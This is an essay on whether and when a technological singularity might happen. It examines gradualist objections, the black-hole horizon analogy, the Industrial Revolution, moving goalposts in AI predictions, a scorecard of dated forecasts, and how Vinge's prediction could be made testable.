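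Gradual causes can also have a sudden effect. Fine compares the paradox of the heap with the belief that if some number of straws does not break a camel's back, one more will not break it either. A broken back is not vague, and at some point one more straw does break it. AI systems might likewise improve by small steps until one can design its own successor, after which events move much faster. Gradual improvement so far does not by itself rule this out.

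Vinge's definition of the singularity does not require suddenness. In September 1998 he listed three possibilities for planning purposes: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and a singularity that either does not happen or "is not recognizable". Gradual change would rule out a hard takeoff. This would be a real success for the gradualist, because Vinge thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but a soft takeoff would still be possible.

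Some critics infer directly from the lack of a date that there is no singularity. Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, writes that nobody will ever look back and say it occurred on such-and-such a date. He gives good reasons. People differ widely in intelligence, so machines will not overtake all of them at once, and machines already far exceed people at some tasks while lagging far behind at others. He adds that some things can't be predicted even seconds ahead while others can be predicted billions of years ahead, so there is no single point beyond which prediction fails.

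Yet Tyler expects that the dominant form of life will one day be unable to interbreed with people of the 21st century, or will seem incomprehensible to them. Biologists could not date that change to a day either, since every generation could breed with its parents' generation. He calls such changes growth, and thinks "singularity" is a bad name because it suggests something infinite or unique. His complaint about the word is reasonable, but he still accepts that gradual change can take the world beyond what people today could understand.

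### Falling into a black hole

The comparison with black holes has encouraged people to expect a sudden break. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly describes an object passing a point from which nothing can escape, and calls this event a singularity. Tyler complains that popular definitions of the technological singularity are unclear about whether the term refers to an event horizon or a singularity.

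In physics, the singularity of an ordinary black hole is at its centre, deep inside the event horizon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes*. NASA (2024) simulated a camera falling into a black hole with 4.3 million times the mass of the Sun, about the same as the one at the centre of our galaxy. Its horizon is some 12.5 million kilometres from the singularity. After crossing the horizon, the camera lasts 12.8 seconds before tidal forces, the differences in gravity between its near and far sides, tear it apart.

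A traveller can cross the horizon without noticing because nothing is infinite there, according to a LibreTexts textbook. But the black hole has to be large. According to notes from the University of Maryland, the tidal force at the horizon is proportional to 1/M², where M is the black hole's mass. The force is therefore about 185 billion times weaker for the black hole in the simulation than for one with the mass of ten Suns. The smaller black hole would kill a traveller before they reached its horizon.

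The traveller can't find the horizon by examining the space around them, because its position depends on whether light leaving it will ever escape. Someone who knew the black hole's mass could calculate where the horizon was, but would feel no different on crossing it. After crossing, they could no longer escape in any rocket, though a powerful enough one could still have got them away from just outside.

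The image of an event horizon therefore counts against the gradualist's argument, because life may feel ordinary from one day to the next while people cross a boundary that matters enormously. It fits Altman's remark that humanity is "past the event horizon" better than it fits Kelly's mirage. But it shows only that an unnoticed crossing makes sense, not that anybody has made one, and a technological boundary need not be as exact as an event horizon or as impossible to recross.

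### Recognising the change afterwards

Kelly's strongest point is that people can't perceive a great transition from within. This point doesn't depend on black holes or on his argument about curves. He compares people in a transition to neurons in a growing brain. He suggests that, to a neuron, the growth from a few cells to an alert mind would look like a slow gathering of more neurons. The writer Esther Dyson offered him the more familiar example of waking up. Dreamers don't know that they could wake, but after waking they understand what happened.

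His historical examples are language and writing, each of which he calls a singularity "of sorts". If so, people have already been through two. This is hard to reconcile with the preface to the reposted essay, where he concludes that the singularity "never comes". He also writes there that it will always seem about to happen "even if the shift point has already past", which allows that it may already have come.

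Kelly can avoid the contradiction by using "singularity" only for the sudden break that people imagine, and another word for the real change. He would then be saying that the break never comes and that people notice the real change late. This position is coherent and probably what he means, but it describes what crossing such a boundary is like and gives no reason to think that nobody crosses one.

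Vinge's third possibility, a singularity that people do not recognise, fits this position well. He grouped it with no singularity at all, presumably because people would plan the same way for both. Yet the outcomes are very different, because after an unrecognised singularity people would be wrong to think they still understood their world.

Vinge also mentioned a scenario called Metaman, in which humanity and its machines together become a superhuman being, probably through a very gentle takeoff. At an AI conference in 1982, an audience member told him that this version had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan took a similar view on the email list in 1998. He argued that companies and markets could already make things, such as a Boeing 747, that were too complex for any one person to understand. He thought that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the singularity had already happened,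 or that people were in the middle of it, because of language, money, writing and law. He added that human beings could dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist saw only a modest rise in national income.

Claims that a singularity has already passed unnoticed are difficult to test. If one can pass without anyone recognising it, the fact that nobody noticed is not evidence against it, and almost any period could contain one. Anyone who claims that one happened centuries ago should at least be able to name something that people before it could not have foreseen and people after it took for granted.

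The psychology of vague words may help to explain why people notice such a boundary only after crossing it. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested that when someone goes through a series step by step and finally switches from one word to another, they become willing to apply the new word to the last few cases too, although they had just described them differently. Someone who decides on Friday that people have crossed the singularity will then probably say the same about Thursday and Wednesday, so the crossing will seem to have happened before they noticed it.

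Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, describe a similar effect with pairs of ages. People count someone of exactly 65 as old when comparing them with someone a day older, and as middle-aged when comparing them with someone a day younger. These findings are about how people use words, so they explain why nobody can name the day of a crossing, but they don't establish whether there was one.

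Kelly's examples give his claim only limited support. Nobody can know what the first speakers noticed, because they left no records. Language probably took so many generations to develop that no one lived through much of the change. Writing is a better test, and some people thought about its effects while it was still spreading. In the *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Plato tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful. By then writing was thousands of years old, but most Greeks still could not read.

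### The Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is much better documented, but historians have never agreed on when it began. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures made the term popular in English in the 1880s, dated it from 1760. Others prefer the 1780s, and some go back to 1709, when Abraham Darby began smelting iron with coke instead of charcoal.

Yet Britain clearly changed from a farming country to an industrial one, even though no exact date marks the change. Around 1750 about a fifth of the English population lived in towns, and the census of 1851 found that more than half of the people of England and Wales did. If a single day could never make the difference between a farming country and an industrial one, then Britain, a farming country in 1700, would still have been one in 1900, some 73,000 days later.

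The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per person grew by about half a percent a year, or less, until around 1830. At that rate, income rises by 5% in a decade and takes about 140 years to double. A bad harvest or a war could easily hide such growth from the people living through it.

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, among the best economic thinkers of their time, missed the most important change happening around them. The historian E. A. Wrigley has stressed that all three expected growth to reach limits, largely because the supply of good land was fixed. They were writing between the 1770s and the 1820s, while people were learning to escape those limits by burning coal.

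But other people noticed a great deal. From 1811, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines they blamed for lower wages and lost work. By 1815 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun was astonished at how quickly British manufacturing had grown in thirty years. Kelly's claim that such changes are completely imperceptible from within is therefore too strong. People could see the machines and factories, but they mostly did not foresee that growth would continue for another two centuries.

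Some people recognised the change as a turning point while it was still under way. In 1845, 85 years after Toynbee's starting date, Friedrich Engels wrote that an industrial revolution had transformed the whole of English society. The census that found most people living in towns came six years later.

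## Moving goalposts and predictions of a singularity

Engels could call Britain's transformation a revolution because most of it had already happened. Someone who predicts a singularity has to say in advance what would count as one. Both believers and sceptics are accused of *moving the goalposts*, which means changing the standard for success or failure after making a prediction.

### Three complaints

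Sceptics complain that believers repeatedly postpone the singularity, or keep the predicted date but describe a less impressive event. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be 20 years away.

Believers complain that sceptics stop treating a feat as a sign of intelligence once a machine manages it, a pattern called the *AI effect*. Chess is the usual example. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might rather talk about poetry than play. IBM's Deep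 Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Many people then decided that chess needs fast searching more than intelligence.

People who changed their standard for AI after Deep Blue's win in 1997 may have learned something. Brilliant chess players can also hold a conversation and cook dinner, so before then it was reasonable to think that a machine with the first ability would have the others. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess brilliantly without being able to do the rest. It would have been unfair to pretend that nobody had ever thought chess important, or to keep raising the standard without saying what would be enough. Hofstadter's book records a joke by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet, a definition under which AI can never be achieved, however capable machines become.

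A similar complaint applies to the definition of the singularity itself, rather than to anyone's honesty. If the singularity is the limit of what people can foresee from the present, it moves as time passes.

### A boundary that moves with the date

Suppose a woman can always see ten years ahead, and she calls the limit of her foresight the singularity. In 2006 she says it lies in 2016, in 2016 she says 2026, and in 2026 she says 2036. She has told the truth every time and has never changed her definition. Yet she can never reach or miss this limit, so her prediction can neither come true nor fail. The date moves without any bad faith on her part because it is defined relative to the present, as "tomorrow" is.

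She can solve the problem by putting a date in the definition. "The limit of what I could foresee in 2006" always refers to 2016, so in 2026 anyone can compare the world with what she expected. The gradualist needs to fix a date too, because if the boundary moves with the present, no discovery about technology could make "nobody will ever reach it" false.

In 1998 Alexander Chislenko described another way honest people can keep moving the singularity, by changing what they measure. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to slow down. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. People had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy consumption until that slowed too, then expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory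 and speed. Each time, all of history looked like preparation for the latest explosion, and people forgot they had recently been just as excited about something else.

Vinge agreed that people do this, but he thought computing was a special case. Powerful computers have a plausible connection to superhuman intelligence, which gave him an "external, objective excuse" for watching hardware more closely than other trends. If superhuman intelligence never came, he expected people to become enthusiastic about other things.

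Vinge's answer is reasonable for his own prediction, because he was interested in superhuman intelligence and used hardware only as a sign of how close it might be. Someone with a fixed target can change indicators without cheating, as a doctor can switch from a thermometer to a blood test when looking for the same infection. But the doomsday equation of 1960 was about population itself, so anyone who replaced it with a graph of energy use was making a new prediction and should have counted the old one as a failure.

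But hardware and intelligence are less closely connected than Vinge's phrase suggests. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, borrowing Vinge's example of a dog that thinks very fast and still can't play chess. Since 1998 attention has moved again, from chip speed to test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete. These measures are closer to what Vinge cared about, so the change looks more like an improvement in measurement than a way to avoid admitting a failed prediction.

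### What became of the dated predictions

A date makes a prediction much easier to check. The table lists some of the best-known ones.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1985 | Failed |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with average human general intelligence in three to eight years | Failed |
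| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001 | A singularity by 2020 at the latest | Failed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045 | Three and 19 years left |

Minsky later said the journalist who reported his prediction had misquoted him. Good gave his prediction only a better-than-even chance, so he could have been reasonable and unlucky, though nothing that happened by 2000 suggests it was close to coming true.

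The failed predictions are weak evidence that a singularity will never happen. Before an event first happens, every predicted date that has passed was wrong, whether the event comes the following year or never. In June 1969, a month before the first Moon landing, everyone who had predicted an earlier date had been wrong. The failures do show that the people who published dates tended to be too optimistic.

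In 1993, Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would come "during the next thirty years", a period that a reader could restart at any time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge added a range from 2005 to 2030. His prediction failed in 2023 by the first deadline, but the second, which was meant to be more exact, runs until the end of 2030.

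Vinge (2010) reported that friends had started asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and he answered with the same dates as before. His description of the event was much less steady. The "opaque wall" of 1993 had become progress that was merely "less understandable" by 1998. If that moved a goalpost, he had moved it back by the time of *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk on how the future might look without a singularity, in which he said that events beyond it were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

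*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as a target for building a self-improving AI, with 2005 as preferable. The target was a deadline rather than a prediction, because Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity first. He wrote that it was "not the most likely date". People often misreport this. Kevin Kelly, for example, listed him in an essay on predicted dates as having predicted a singularity in 2005.

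Yudkowsky made a real prediction two years later, and it was wrong. A member of an email list remembered his date as 2035, then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020, and that 2025 was so far past the expected date that the man could rely on it. His date had been moving closer, whereas sceptics complain that predicted dates keep moving later. One reason was that he had reduced his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Another was that he had stopped asking how late the singularity could be and begun asking how soon he needed to act, which is not evidence about the date. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

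### How Kurzweil kept his dates

Quiggin's charge of postponement doesn't fit Kurzweil, although Quiggin's article consists mostly of his own 2005 review of Kurzweil's work. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045. In *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was keeping his predictions for both 2029 and 2045. The singularity he predicted is now 19 years away, down from 40 in 2005.

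Quiggin has a better argument in the review itself. He thought progress was very fast in computing but had become very slow almost everywhere else, including transport. He had waited six weeks for the book to arrive from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to bring it. He was objecting to how broad Kurzweil expected the singularity to be, and the objection would still be a good one if machines reached human level exactly when Kurzweil predicted.

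Kurzweil has changed the meaning of his two dates more than the dates themselves. In a 2022 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he described 2029 as the year when computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil could have said that his prediction had come true early. But according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of one of his interviews, he now says that passing the Turing test only matches an ordinary person and that human-level AI requires expertise in thousands of fields, which makes his prediction harder to fulfil.

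The figures for 2045, by contrast, have become smaller. In 2005 he expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. By 2024 he was saying that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold, as in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, and the Lifeboat Foundation's summary puts the increase at a thousandfold. These may be different quantities, and nobody knows how to measure any of them, so people in 2045 may still not agree on whether the prediction came true.

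In 2002 Kurzweil made a much more precise version of the 2029 prediction when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours, so a five-minute chat doesn't settle the bet. Both men agreed to these rules before any machine came close to passing.

### Always twenty years away

The comparison with fusion is about AI researchers in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the middle of a range. Of the 62 dated predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) attributed to non-experts. The 15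 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.

They also tested Kelly's "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death, which was evidence against this explanation.

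The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had a column for predictions that relied on expert *authority*, but none for experts. The authority column excluded experts who gave reasons and included non-experts who quoted experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

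Armstrong then compared people by occupation.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People continued to predict dates about twenty years ahead, but they were mostly people who had chosen to work on general AI or to write about the future, who are also the most likely to publish a date. In a survey from the early 1970s, most computer scientists thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but the database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction. The record of public predictions therefore exaggerates how optimistic the field was.

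A forecaster can honestly predict, year after year, that AI is still twenty or so years away. Suppose that AI needs one missing idea, and that each year there is a 4% chance of somebody finding it. The average wait is 25 years, and if nobody finds the idea this year, the average wait next year will still be 25 years, just as an unstable atom that has survived until today is no closer to decaying. A forecaster who always answers "25 years" is then correct every time. But the chance of 75 years passing without success would be 0.96^75, or about 5%, so after that long she should suspect that 4% was too high.

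Armstrong and Sotala make a related distinction between *grind*, steady work that people can forecast fairly well, and *insight*, which they can't. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is a forecast of grind, since he calculated when computers would be powerful enough. Such a forecast works only if no new insight is needed. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012, its age suggested to them that nobody was about to solve it, and the proof came 14 years later.

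The complaint that believers keep postponing the date is about individuals changing their minds, so pooling predictions from different people can't show that it is true. Vinge and Kurzweil kept their dates, while Yudkowsky moved his earlier, and it has now passed. Sceptics' dates have moved too. Kurzweil recalls that at a Stanford conference soon after his 1999 prediction, the average estimate was that human-level AI was a hundred years away. He is not a neutral source, but few AI researchers would give such an estimate today.

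### Claims that it has arrived

Altman is the clearest case of a believer changing the date of the singularity. In July 2026 he announced that it had arrived, and by December he put it in the future again. No setback for AI in those months would explain the change. He may have meant something slightly different each time, but this is hard to tell because he never said what would count as a singularity.

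The replies have the same weakness. Brian Jackson, the analyst who called Altman's claim premature, used a standard that Altman had never accepted. Elon Musk predicted general AI in 2026. Kurzweil responded, in an interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, that many things would remind people of it, but "we really won't be convinced in 2026". Being convinced depends on people's judgment, and the AI effect could delay it for years.

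Older standards are more useful here, because nobody chose them with today's systems in mind. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. AI systems can now prove theorems that the best mathematicians failed to prove for more than a century, but some professional forecasters still beat every bot. Good's machine has therefore not arrived, although a machine that can pass for human in a five-minute Turing test has.

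### When a harder test is fair

A new standard is fair if the old result still counts. After a high jumper clears two metres, officials can fairly raise the bar to 2.05 because her two metres stay in the record, but they would cheat her if they announced that two metres had never been a real jump.

The ARC-AGI tests show how this works with AI. François Chollet published the first in 2019, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that reward working out a new rule over recalling an old one. AI took about five years to do well on it, with o3 scoring 76% in December 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that o3 scored only 3% on the harder second version, released in March 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on that version, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI did well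 on the third version even sooner.

o3's 76% on the first test still stood after it scored 3% on the second. Anyone who had said that AI would never solve the first test was wrong in 2024 and remained wrong when the second appeared. The low score showed that o3's ability was narrower than its first result suggested. Because the old scores are still available, we can also see that the three versions lasted about five years, 20 months and eight months, though the comparison is rough because the finishing scores differ.

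A series of harder tests could still go on for ever, so it needs a stopping rule. Chollet gave one in December 2024, when he wrote that general AI will be here once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This rules out endless new standards that only a genius could meet. However, if test designers cannot think of such a task, they may simply have run out of ideas.

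A sceptic who wants to replace a standard should also explain what was wrong with it, other than that a machine met it. One such explanation is that Deep Blue can only play chess. Daniel Litt could concede his bet about mathematical papers and still list the human skills the models lacked, because the bet had separated what a machine must produce from how a mathematician would produce it.

### What makes a prediction fixed

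A prediction about foresight has a fixed goalpost if it specifies whose foresight it concerns, what they are trying to foresee, how far ahead they are looking, how their foresight will be measured, and when the prediction should come true. Vinge specified some of these in 1993 and left others open. The table compares his prediction with a version that people could score.

| Question | Vinge in 1993 | A version that people could score |
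|---|---|---|
| Whose foresight? | People in general | A panel of 100 forecasters, chosen in advance |
| About what? | Events after superhuman intelligence | The 20 most important developments of the period, which independent judges choose afterwards |
| How far ahead? | Perhaps "a month or two (or a day or two)" | Two years |
| Measured how? | Not stated | The panel misses at least 16 of the 20, when a similar panel missed no more than 8 in an earlier two-year period |
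| By when? | Between 2005 and 2030 | A superhuman machine by 31 December 2030, with the forecasts scored two years after it appears |

"Superhuman" needs a definition too. Vinge (2005) said a soft takeoff could last years and that even its beginning and end could be "a matter of debate". To prevent that debate, the organisers could now publish a list of fifty kinds of intellectual work, and start counting the two years on the day a single system first beats the best human specialists at all of them.

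On that day, each forecaster would write down up to 50 developments that might happen in the next two years. Without the limit, a forecaster could list everything and never miss anything. A development would count as foreseen if at least half of the panel had listed it.

The earlier panel provides a baseline, because Vinge's milder claim was a comparison with the past. People miss many developments even in ordinary times, so a high number of misses means little without that baseline. If forecasters normally miss 40% of important developments, and the misses are independent, they have about a 1 in 3,200 chance of missing 16 or more out of 20. In practice the misses would not be independent, so the real chance would be higher.

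Vinge might have rejected these numbers, and other choices would be just as reasonable. But once any of them are written down, either side could be shown to be wrong. If the panel still foresees most of what happens after the machine arrives, Vinge's claim about foresight is wrong. If the panel misses nearly everything after years of doing well, a gradualist can't reply that people could still predict events a few days ahead.

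### Scoring Vinge's symptoms

Some of Vinge's predictions can be checked before 2030, because he listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and that radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. In 1998 he added that the best research groups would no longer have crippling shortages of skilled people. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, added that programming would become more like training or teaching.

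He also named signs that the singularity was not coming, which forecasters do less often. In that case, he expected software to remain ordinary engineering and large automation projects to fail more and more spectacularly. Companies would then stop wanting faster hardware because nobody could write software that used it, and chips would stop improving before they reached any physical limit.

| Symptom | When Vinge named it | Late 2026 | Present? |
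|---|---|---|---|
| Programming becomes like training | 1998 and 2005 | Engineers train the leading AI systems on data | Yes |
| Automation of higher-level work | 1993 | AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and has proved famous conjectures | Yes |
| No crippling shortage of researchers | 1998 | AI does a growing share of research, but companies still compete hard for the best people | Partly |
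| Radical ideas soon become commonplace | 1993 | Heads of AI companies discuss the singularity in interviews, but there is no agreed measure | Unclear |
| Lasting technological unemployment | 1993 and 1998 | US unemployment was 4.0% in November | No |
| *Sign of failure:* demand for better hardware dries up | 2005 and 2007 | Companies are buying advanced chips in enormous numbers | No |

HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% and describes hiring as stalled. Vinge meant persistent unemployment, not jobs moving from one industry to another. A 4.0% rate is low by historical standards, so this symptom is absent, at least in the United States.

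The other symptoms would be stronger evidence if they were less likely without a singularity. Suppose someone gave a singularity by 2030 a 30% chance before looking at the table. She thought trained software had a 95% chance of appearing if a singularity was coming, and an 80% chance if AI was only going to be very useful. Seeing trained software should raise her estimate from 30% to only 34%. Lasting unemployment would be better evidence. If she gave it a 50% chance of appearing by now with a singularity on the way, and 5% otherwise, its absence should lower her original 30% to about 18%.

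But those figures are based on the assumption that jobs would disappear quickly, and employers may take years to reorganise their work around a new machine. If she thinks unemployment had only a 10% chance of appearing this early even if a singularity was coming, its absence lowers her estimate from 30% to 29%. Vinge expected the unemployment to come before the singularity, but he never said how long before.
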